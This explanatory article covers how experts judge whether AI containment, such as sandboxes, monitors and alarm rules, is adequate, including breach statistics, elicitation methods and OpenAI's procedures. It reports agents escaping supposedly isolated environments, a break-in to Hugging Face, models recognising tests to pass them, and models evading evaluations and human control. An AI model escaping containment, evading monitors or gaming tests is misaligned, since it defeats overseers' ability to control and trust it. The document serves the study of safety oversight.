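# Expert judgement of whether AI containment is adequate, and how reliable it is

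## What containment is and why experts are asked to judge it

In AI safety, containment means the technical and organisational barriers that keep an AI system from acting outside the environment its developers gave it. The best-known barrier is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which developers run or test a system. Other barriers may include networks with no route to the internet, monitors that halt a run, and rules on which employees may change any of these barriers. Before a company trains, tests or releases a powerful system, someone has to make an adequacy judgement, which is a judgement of whether the barriers are good enough for that system, use and period. Experts make this judgement because neither a test nor a proof can settle whether the barriers are adequate for the systems that cause the most concern.

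Writers discussed containment before today's AI systems existed, using the terms "boxing" and "confinement", which *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats as synonyms for it. A later survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), stresses that confinement covers the information that crosses the boundary as well as physical restriction. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy asked what a container would need before researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most tasks. The container would have to block unintended input and output channels, protect the logs from the system under test, run checks that shut the system down when something looks wrong, allow an exact rerun, return the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and stop simultaneous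 experiments from communicating. No software of the time met all six requirements, but the three researchers believed that existing techniques could if they were layered and combined with a few new components.

Half of that list (intact logs, reliable checks and exact reruns) is there mainly so that people can trust what they see, rather than to prevent escape. An expert who judges containment depends on such records. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) likewise includes evidence capture in its definition of a sandbox, a controlled environment that also has means of isolation, monitoring and intervention. Under its definition, a full description of a sandbox includes the residual risk, meaning whatever the experiment did not cover. In the paper's example of a warehouse robot on a test stand, contact with people is a residual risk because the stand did not reproduce it.

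### Three questions inside one verdict

The question "Will it hold?" combines three questions that call for different evidence: whether the barriers match their description, whether the system is able to pass them, and whether it would try.

Barriers may not match their description, so they need to be inspected. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after an agent reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. An expert who had judged that environment from its documentation would have been assessing barriers that did not work as described.

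Whether the system can pass the barriers depends on the system as much as on the barriers. Babcock and colleagues required a container to stay secure even if the system is significantly more intelligent than its developers expected, because developers use a container when they do not know what a system can do. Evidence about whether the barriers hold usually comes from red-teaming, in which people or models deliberately attack them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the live internet, leave their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

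Whether the system would try to escape depends on its dispositions, which a security engineer is not specially qualified to judge. Babcock and colleagues argued that a wide range of goals, though not all, would give a capable system reasons to take control of its test environment or copy itself elsewhere. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave this question more weight than the other two. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she called an exclusive focus on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives and more skill will keep looking for holes.

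Multiplying the answers to the last two questions gives the chance of a breach. Suppose that a model attempts to get out in 1 run out of 100, and that 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The chance of a breach is then 1 in 100,000 per run. If an equally skilled model in the same sandbox made the attempt in every run, the chance would be 1 in 1,000. Two experts may both call the first arrangement adequate, one because they trust the sandbox and the other because they trust the model, but only the first expert's reason would still apply after the model was replaced.

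Developers divide their safeguards along similar lines. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists security measures, which limit what a system can access or affect; alignment, which makes harmful or unauthorised action less likely; and monitoring, which detects such action and lets people respond. Monitoring matters to an expert's judgement because a breach that staff stop within minutes is a smaller failure than one they discover a week later. Experts therefore need to know whether "failure" means crossing the boundary or doing harm beyond it.

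### Adequate for what

Whether a barrier is adequate depends on the context in which it is used. The same is true of safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) requires such an argument to state its scope and objectives, and to start from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. A judgement about containment therefore has to name the system, the task, the period and the tolerated probability of failure.

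The system includes the tools and software around the model, since these change what the model can do. The task determines how much access the model needs, and therefore how much the developer can restrict it. A sandbox that is adequate for a training run may well be wrong for an office assistant. Babcock and colleagues sorted containment into light, medium and heavy by how much it burdens the developer. At the heavy end, a system that may only answer a few multiple-choice questions has little chance to persuade an operator to do anything, but it is also of little use. OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls once people use the model for practical work. At each stage, it asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

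Buhl and colleagues illustrate what a complete statement looks like, including the period and the probability. Their sketch of a safety case counts a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches 1 in 10 million per year. The argument holds only while capabilities stay within a margin, which includes one year's expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. Once capabilities exceed that margin, the developer has to prepare a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case of this form would be sound, and the number is not an agreed standard.

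A breach estimate that leaves out the period it covers can make a high risk look low. At a breach rate of 1 in 10,000 per run, a developer who carries out 10,000 runs in a year has a 63% chance of at least one breach that year.

### Why clean tests do not settle it

The natural way to check a sandbox is to run the system in it many times and count the breaches. Suppose there are none in $n$ independent runs. If the true chance of a breach is $p$ per run, a clean record has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

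$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which Hanley, a Canadian statistician, gave in a 1983 paper called *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise take a run of uneventful operations as proof that a technique is safe. By this rule, 300 clean runs can support a claim that the breach rate is at most 1 in 100, while a claim of at most 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean runs. According to the documentation for reliability, a software library for engineers, the exact requirement for 1 in 1,000 is 2,995 clean items, and a single failure during the test invalidates the bound. One breach raises the requirement for 1 in 10,000 to about 47,000 runs.

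Doing 30,000 runs is feasible for software. If each takes a day and a thousand run in parallel, they take a month. But the tolerance in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a rate of 1 in 10 million per year, is far too strict to test this way. If one clean year of operation counts as one trial, it would take 30 million trials.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a breach. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who find a count of zero to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. If monitors catch only half of all breaches, the bound doubles to $6/n$. The runs must also be independent and typical of later use. Thirty thousand repeats of one task are poor evidence about another. Agents that exchange messages, as OpenAI's did before they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026,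 do not provide independent trials.

More runs can fix some of these weaknesses, but the next system will still be more capable than the one tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had to pause internal access to a model trained for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company built new evaluations from those failures before it restored limited access. Cotra expects agents to be much more capable within six months, so someone has to judge how much has changed before a clean record from spring can be used as evidence about an autumn model.

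A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Babcock and colleagues expected that a system aware of a test would act to pass it, even if it lacked the property being tested. If a model recognises every test and behaves well whenever it does, it will produce 30,000 clean runs, or 30 million, but the bound of $3/n$ will apply only to test conditions. Developers now treat this as a practical problem. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call on them to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

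Finally, some failures are too dangerous to provoke. Nobody can responsibly let a dangerous system attack real infrastructure to count how often it succeeds. Babcock and colleagues point out that the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. A developer can use a simulated target instead, but then has to argue that the simulation resembles the real target in the respects that matter.

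*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people, and that containment is therefore incomputable in general. This rules out a universal checker that could replace expert judgement, though it leaves open a proof about one particular system in one particular container.

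Someone must still judge how strong a claim the evidence supports. Singh and colleagues usefully propose that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than its weakest necessary piece of evidence. Under that rule, a developer with 30,000 clean runs has a weak claim if it has no idea whether the model recognised the test, and another 30,000 runs would not strengthen the claim. The developer still has to ask someone how weak the weakest piece is, because the rule provides no way to measure that. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the same problem in other fields. Practitioners cannot run controlled experiments on real adversaries or observe how often a proposed reactor would fail, so they use structured expert judgement to estimate the quantities they cannot measure.

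### Four ways to mark an expert

Reliability, when the thing under judgement is an expert, covers four separate properties.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Suppose an expert gives each of 50 sandboxes a 10% chance of failing when a red team attacks it. She is well calibrated if five fail, but was far too confident in the sandboxes if twenty fail.

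Informativeness is how narrow an expert's stated ranges are. If two experts are asked what share of attacks will get through a sandbox, one might answer 2% to 6% and the other 0% to 100%. The second answer cannot be wrong, but it is useless because it covers every possible value.

Accuracy is how close a judgement comes to the measured outcome. If the red team gets through in 8 of 200 attempts, the measured rate is 4%. An estimate of 5% is off by one percentage point, and an estimate of 20% is off by sixteen.

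Agreement is the extent to which experts judging the same case give the same answer. If five experts estimate that 1%, 1%, 2%, 1% and 2% of attacks will succeed, they agree closely. But if the red team then succeeds in 60 of 200 attempts, or 30%, all five estimates were far too low.

In practice too, a panel can have one of these properties without the other. Lorenz and Fritz used panels of language models, in place of human experts, to estimate how often various AI agents succeed at three sets of cybersecurity tasks, where the true rates were available. With the two most advanced models, the estimates missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the mean of the other agents. Yet the panellists' ranges around their estimates contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading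 those ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. Human panels may differ, but a reader who saw only the small average errors here would have trusted the ranges too much.

Agreement is the property most easily mistaken for accuracy, and a little arithmetic explains why it should not be. Split each expert's error into a part that the whole panel shares, with standard deviation $\tau$, and a part peculiar to the expert, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $k$ experts then has an error with variance

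$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Adding experts shrinks the second term but not the first. If $\tau$ is 3 percentage points and $\sigma$ is 2, a single expert has a typical error of 3.6 points, a panel of sixteen has one of about 3.0, and no panel, however large, has one below 3. The spread of the experts' answers reflects only $\sigma$, so an outsider who sees them cluster within a couple of points learns nothing about $\tau$.

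Experts who judge containment can come to share an error in many ways. They may read the same outdated system description, or rely on the same test results from a model that recognised that it was being tested. Their experience may also come from software that never tried to escape. Because experts are fallible, Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with human panels only as corroboration and give more weight to calibration against answers they can check.

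Such checks are hard to get for the rare failures that matter most. Suppose an expert gives every sandbox a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing within the year, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. If she judged 100 sandboxes, there would still be a 90% chance that none failed that year, and her record would look perfect. By the rule of three, she would need about 30,000 comparable cases without a failure before her record alone could support her estimate. Organisers of expert panels therefore score people on related questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn, and have to assume that skill on those questions carries over.

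## How panels of experts are questioned and their answers combined

Expert elicitation is a procedure for obtaining experts' estimates, usually as probabilities or ranges. The organisers decide beforehand whom to ask, what the experts will read, how to word the questions and how to combine the answers. If a company instead asked its head of security whether a new sandbox was good enough, it would get an expert judgement, but nobody could later tell how she had interpreted the question, how sure she was, or whether an equally qualified colleague would have answered differently.

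Four well-known methods are the Delphi method, the IDEA protocol, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) and Cooke's classical model. They share most of their steps but differ in how much the experts may talk to each other and in how the organisers handle any remaining disagreement.

### The steps of an elicitation

The organisers start by choosing experts. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, list three advantages an expert might have over a layperson: private information, an understanding of the causes, and general skill at extrapolating from the past. For a sandbox, different people probably have these advantages. The company's engineers know how they configured it, and outside security researchers know how such barriers tend to fail. Superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their measured record of accurate forecasts, are good at turning evidence into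 probabilities. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement may deserve special standing only where people understand the local causes well. By that standard, an engineer's judgement deserves extra weight on whether a network setting blocks traffic, but much less on what an unprecedented model will attempt.

The experts an organiser wants for a panel are often busy. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) invited twenty specialists in AI and cybersecurity to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, and seven stayed long enough to answer every question.

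The organisers next brief the experts. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, the statistician Anthony O'Hagan advises organisers to prepare an evidence dossier, a single document with the most relevant existing evidence. A dossier on containment might hold the network diagram, the latest audit, the results of red-team attacks and a list of past incidents. If everyone reads the same dossier, the experts no longer disagree merely because they know different things, but the whole panel would also share any error in the network diagram.

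The organisers also have to write questions that can be resolved, meaning that someone could later establish the answer. "Is the sandbox secure?" does not meet this standard. A better question is "In how many of the next 10,000 training runs, with this model and these network settings, will the system send data to an outside address?" Someone could answer that from the logs, provided they are complete. Experts may still interpret a carefully worded question differently. In the workshop, Murray and colleagues asked how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with help from a language model of a stated ability. They discarded two experts' answers after conversations confirmed that both had misread the question.

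It is good practice to ask experts for the lowest plausible value first, then the highest, and then the best estimate. People who begin with a best estimate tend to anchor on it and set their range too close around it. For the 10,000 runs, an expert might answer 0, 40 and 3. The best estimate does not have to be in the middle of the range, and *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) told its panel so explicitly. This matters for breach rates, which cannot fall below zero but can be many times higher than anyone expected.

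Some organisers fix the confidence level of the range in advance, while others let each expert state how sure she is that it contains the true value. Ranges with different confidence levels must be converted to the same level before they are compared, often by stretching them in proportion. Suppose an expert gives a best estimate of 10% and is 60% confident in a range of 5% to 20%. To turn this into a 90% range, the organiser multiplies the distance on each side of the estimate by 90/60, which gives 2.5% to 25%. This is only an approximation, since the expert did not give the wider range herself.

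After giving their first answers, the experts see what the others wrote, exchange reasons and answer again. Murray and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for each of their five questions: seven and a half for reading and a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for revision. This is very little time for a technical question, and the pace may be partly why one question was misread. They split the panel in two because groups of more than five tend not to use everyone's opinion fully, and they put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study on natural resource management, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) found that feedback and discussion helped to clear up ambiguous language and further improved the estimates.

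Finally, the organisers combine the answers, and their choice of rule can determine whether the containment is judged adequate. Suppose five experts put the chance that a sandbox fails within a year at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 40%. The mean is 10% and the median is 2%. A company that tolerates a risk of up to 5% would reject the sandbox if it used the mean and accept it if it used the median. The organisers should therefore choose the rule before they see the estimates.

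### What Delphi, IDEA and SHELF do with disagreement

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own, often over two or three rounds. They need not meet. The expert who answered 40% can write that she has seen similar barriers fail elsewhere, and the others will judge her reason without knowing whether it came from a professor or a junior engineer. Anonymity removes the influence of rank and loud voices, but not the influence of the majority. If four people out of five are near 2%, the fifth may move towards them without having learned anything new. Written comments also make it hard to question an expert closely about what she saw.

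Healthcare Economist points out that the experts in a Delphi study still hold separate judgements at the end, so the organisers need a rule for pooling them. Many organisers report the median and a measure of how closely the panel agreed.

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives instructions for the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a modified Delphi in which the experts talk to each other. They investigate the question and answer it privately, discuss the results with a facilitator, and then make a second private estimate. The organisers combine these second estimates mathematically. During the discussion, the others can ask the expert who answered 40% what exactly failed and whether this sandbox has the same weakness. Since nobody has to agree and the final answers are private, a forceful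 speaker has less influence than in an ordinary meeting. He can still persuade people during the discussion, however, and the facilitator has to make sure that others get to speak.

SHELF, by contrast, asks experts to reach a consensus. The statisticians O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it and published it as a package of protocols and templates for running an elicitation. Oakley's *Expert elicitation* describes one aim as building a full probability distribution (a curve that gives a probability to every range of values) from a few simple judgements. Experts first write down their judgements privately, then compare and discuss them. Together they agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion, though they can keep their personal opinions. For the five answers above, such an observer might put most of the probability near 2% but leave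 a long tail towards 40%, which the median would hide.

This procedure depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to stop a senior member from dictating the outsider's view. O'Hagan writes in *SHELF* that an untrained facilitator should be able to run a competent elicitation by following the documentation carefully, though he thinks most would benefit from training. A company that asks its own staff to judge its sandbox would be a hard test of that claim, because an engineer may find it difficult to argue for a high failure rate in front of a manager whose launch date depends on a low one. For such a panel, collecting each member's final answer privately seems safer than having the group negotiate a shared one.

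Researchers have not yet established which design is best in general. Hanea reviews the choices practitioners face across IDEA, SHELF and the classical model, identifies gaps in the evidence, and calls for larger, replicable experiments. Rae and Alexander conclude that good elicitation and the use of several experts improve judgements, but find no evidence that complicated processing of the answers works better than simple ways of combining them.

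### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts' answers by their performance on a test, instead of taking a plain average or negotiating a consensus. The experts first answer seed questions, whose answers can be checked, and then target questions, which are the questions of interest. The organisers score each expert on calibration and informativeness and give more weight to those with higher scores, regardless of seniority or eloquence.

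Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the mathematics. For every question, an expert usually gives three numbers, her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The 5% quantile is the value that she thinks the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below; the 50% quantile is her median. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, to which she has in effect assigned the probabilities

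$$p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05).$$

The organisers count how many of the true answers fall in each band. Let $s_k$ be the share in band $k$. The mismatch between these shares and the stated probabilities is the relative entropy

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln \frac{s_k}{p_k},$$

where an empty band adds zero. $I(s,p)$ is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. If the expert is well calibrated and the $N$ seed questions are independent, then $2N \cdot I(s,p)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how large such mismatches become by chance. The calibration score is

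$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \geq 2N \cdot I(s,p)\right).$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that bad luck is a poor explanation for the expert's result.

Take two experts who answer ten seed questions:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected number | Expert A | Expert B |
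|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| $2N \cdot I(s,p)$ | | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score $C$ | | 0.83 | 0.002 |

For expert A, the mismatch is $0.2\ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.8\ln(0.40/0.45) \approx 0.044$, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. Expert B's ranges should have contained the truth nine times out of ten but did so only four times out of ten. A third expert whose ranges contained all ten answers, five on each side of the median, would score about 0.55, below expert A. 90% ranges should sometimes miss, so ten hits out of ten weakly suggest that the ranges are too wide.

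For informativeness, the model uses an information score. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at both ends. If band $k$ covers a share $r_k$ of that interval, the expert's information on the question is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

and the information score is the average over all seed questions. Suppose one question asks how many minutes staff took to stop a run after an alarm, and that all the quantiles and the true answer lie between 10 and 110 minutes. The extended interval then runs from 0 to 120. Expert A's quantiles are 20, 50 and 100 minutes, which give her a score of 0.18. Expert B's are 50, 60 and 70 minutes, and his score is 1.31, because he packs 90% of his probability into a sixth of the interval.

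An expert's weight is the product of their calibration and information scores, rescaled so that all the experts' weights add up to 1. If the scores on this question are typical, expert A's product is about 0.148 and expert B's about 0.0024, so A receives 98% of the weight in a panel of two. B was seven times as informative, but A's calibration score was more than 400 times as high. Calibration usually determines the weights, because calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds. The organisers may also set a calibration cut-off and give no weight to anyone who scores below it. They choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions when the panel is scored as if it were one more expert.

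Suppose both experts give those same quantiles for a target question about the next model, and the probability is spread evenly within each band. Expert A then gives a 32% chance that stopping a run will take more than 70 minutes, and expert B gives 5%. Equal weights put the combined chance at 18.5%, and performance weights put it at almost 32%. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, 2020) describes equal weighting as the most straightforward scheme. Whether the performance-weighted figure is better depends on whether skill on the seed questions carries over to the target question, which specialists still dispute.

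### What could serve as a seed question for containment

A useful seed question resembles the target but has an answer that the organisers can check and the experts do not know. The study of Brexit and food prices offers a simple pattern, since its facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices for a panel that would go on to estimate future changes. For containment, a developer could draw on its unpublished records and ask:

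- what share of red-team attacks got through last year's sandbox;
- how many minutes monitors took to flag a violation that staff had planted as a drill;
- how many of 200 test environments had network settings that differed from their documentation;
- in what share of test runs an earlier model remarked that it was being tested.

These questions cover whether barriers match their description, whether a system can get past them, how quickly people respond, and how reliable the tests are. They are much less useful for judging whether a more capable model would try to get out, because there are few past answers to ask about. The company's own engineers may also remember the figures, so an organiser would have to take their seed questions from another company or wait for results that nobody has seen yet.

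Ten seed questions about the same model would be a poor set, because if that model turned out to be far more capable than anyone expected, the true answers would fall on the same side of every expert's range. Calleo shows that the usual calibration score is too harsh when questions are related in this way. In his simulations, it rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three social science studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 related seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

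If the ten questions put to the two experts above carried the information of only five, Calleo's simplest correction would halve the test statistic. Expert B's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.06, and his weight from less than 2% to about 31%, without any change in his answers. Adding more questions of the same kind would not solve this. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, the full set cannot carry more information than about 15 independent questions, however many are asked. Spreading the questions over several models, companies and kinds of barrier would be better.

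### A Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risk

The largest recent application to AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method. The study, by MIT FutureTech and others, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Some came through a public form that let people nominate themselves. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey.

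The experts considered 24 categories of risk but rated severity only for those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions. After the first round in September 2025, the researchers showed the experts histograms of the group's answers, along with the anonymous reasons for them, and invited revisions in October and November. Earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged. In all, 214 people finished the three rounds.

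For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% if organisations carried on as they were. The estimate for dangerous capabilities, which include deception, cyber-offence and self-proliferation, was 21.5%, or about 12% with pragmatic precautions. For AI misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, precautions lowered the estimate by 8 percentage points to 9%.

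The researchers defined consensus strictly, as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. They applied this rule only to questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, which used five-point scales. For severity, they reported averages without seeking consensus, and the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The 95% interval around the 21.5% average, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes only how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, and doesn't account for any error they share.

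These forecasts will also be hard to check in 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so two experts could both answer 20% while imagining different events. A loss of $50 billion fell into a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". The researchers also described pragmatic precautions only briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies.

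Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies, and that their experts were not forecasters with a proven record. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for a wider public, omits this caution in its headline that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%. The researchers expect the risks to be correlated, so their probabilities should not be combined as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but the experts never estimated that figure.

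The experts were not asked which precautions work, which is the study's main limitation for judging containment. The fall from 21.5% to 12% shows that they think precautions help, but a developer cannot use it to tell whether its own sandbox is adequate.

### Elicited numbers in cyber risk models

Elicitation can be used more specifically to estimate what a test result implies about real-world harm. SaferAI, a research organisation, began with the workshop described above. The organisers told the experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of creating and deploying malware without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts then estimated the chance if the group had a language model that could solve a given task from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles that researchers use to test AI systems. Murray and colleagues report estimates of 30% to 35% for the models of early 2025.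 The estimates rose to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the hardest of the selected tasks, and opinions varied widely.

Later that year, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine complete risk models, each covering one type of attack. In simplified form, a model calculates

$$\text{expected yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

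The probability that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of success at each step. The experts estimate the probability for each step given that the attacker has completed the previous one. Every factor can change with the AI system's ability, which the researchers measure with Cybench and with BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities.

The researchers used human experts for only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks against small businesses. For the others, they used panels simulated by a language model. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, a full round required 50 sets of answers per expert. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence level. To lighten the work, the researchers left out factors that were already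 at least 85% likely without AI. Following the IDEA protocol, the experts answered in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then answered again.

To combine the answers, a computer program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Each calculation uses only one expert's ranges because someone who expects more attackers may also expect more damage, and mixing one expert's estimate of attackers with another's estimate of damage would lose that connection. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so the pool is equally weighted. There were no seed questions with which to set other weights.

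Weak answers can distort the combined result. In the study by Murray and colleagues, one expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure the researchers had supplied for attackers without AI, which the expert had apparently ignored. Another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability on one factor. The researchers had no true values to compare the answers with, so they checked whether experts who were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were far from their colleagues without being noticeably less sure. The check cannot identify who was right, and the researchers accept that all nine experts could be far from the truth.

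In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models also concern criminals who misuse AI, not systems that leave their sandbox. A developer could adapt the structure to containment by replacing attackers with training runs, attempts per attacker with the share of runs in which the system tries to get out, and the steps of an attack with the barriers the system must pass. The experts would then have to estimate how likely a system is to pass each barrier given that it passed the previous one, because passing one barrier shows some of the skill needed for the next.

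## Who judges AI containment today and what they examine

AI companies mostly judge their own containment. Their managers and committees reach verdicts by reading the evidence and arguing over it, rather than by using panels that answer seed questions. Outsiders have reviewed some of these verdicts, in one case with access to a company's internal code and in another with little more than a company's published papers. None of the reviewers described below had the power to stop a training run.

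### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks revised in April 2025, an internal group of leaders from several departments, the Safety Advisory Group, gives expert advice on which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The policy deals mainly with release, but a model that reaches "Critical", the highest grade of dangerous capability, also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

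According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Sandhini Agarwal chaired the advisory group in spring 2025, and its leadership rotated in one-year terms meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Serious failures are rare, so someone who leads the group for a year will probably see few of its judgements tested.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, gives more detail on the evidence. Staff decide in advance which test scores would suggest that a model has reached a higher tier of risk, and run the tests before release. They also use expert red-teaming, consultations and some outside evaluations, then form a "holistic judgment". Two rules make the judgement of a model's capabilities more cautious. OpenAI treats a measured capability as a lower bound, because better supporting software may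 bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The risk remaining after safeguards must be within "acceptable levels", which the framework does not quantify. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, but sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be.

The framework has three tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A Tier 1 model completes complex tasks but deceives only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long tasks, and can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the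 parts about self-improvement. A model that can evade evaluations may get a Tier 1 result, so tests of behaviour become less reliable for establishing a model's tier as its true tier rises.

The tiers also do not measure whether a particular sandbox would hold. The framework mentions sandboxing in a single line, among its precautions against insider threats: OpenAI runs models in sandboxes and restricts their outgoing connections by default. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to internal use. An expert judging whether a training environment is adequate would need other documents.

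### Permission to train

OpenAI wrote stricter training rules after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. By August it was also preparing another version of its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI began by judging its research environments one at a time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then built a more restricted way to run code, and the company assessed each workload before letting it resume. It applied the strictest standard to Astra, a family of models that it thought might have Critical cyber capabilities. In August, OpenAI reported that many Astra workloads were still on hold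 until staff moved them to upgraded environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

Staff who respond to alarms make a different kind of judgement, which is whether an alarm is false. OpenAI's monitoring software inspects what models do, and the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the software flagging a concern. If the alert looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so staff don't have to agree on how dangerous the behaviour is before they stop it. But the two limits together allow up to an hour before the pause, and a fast agent can do a great deal in that time. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

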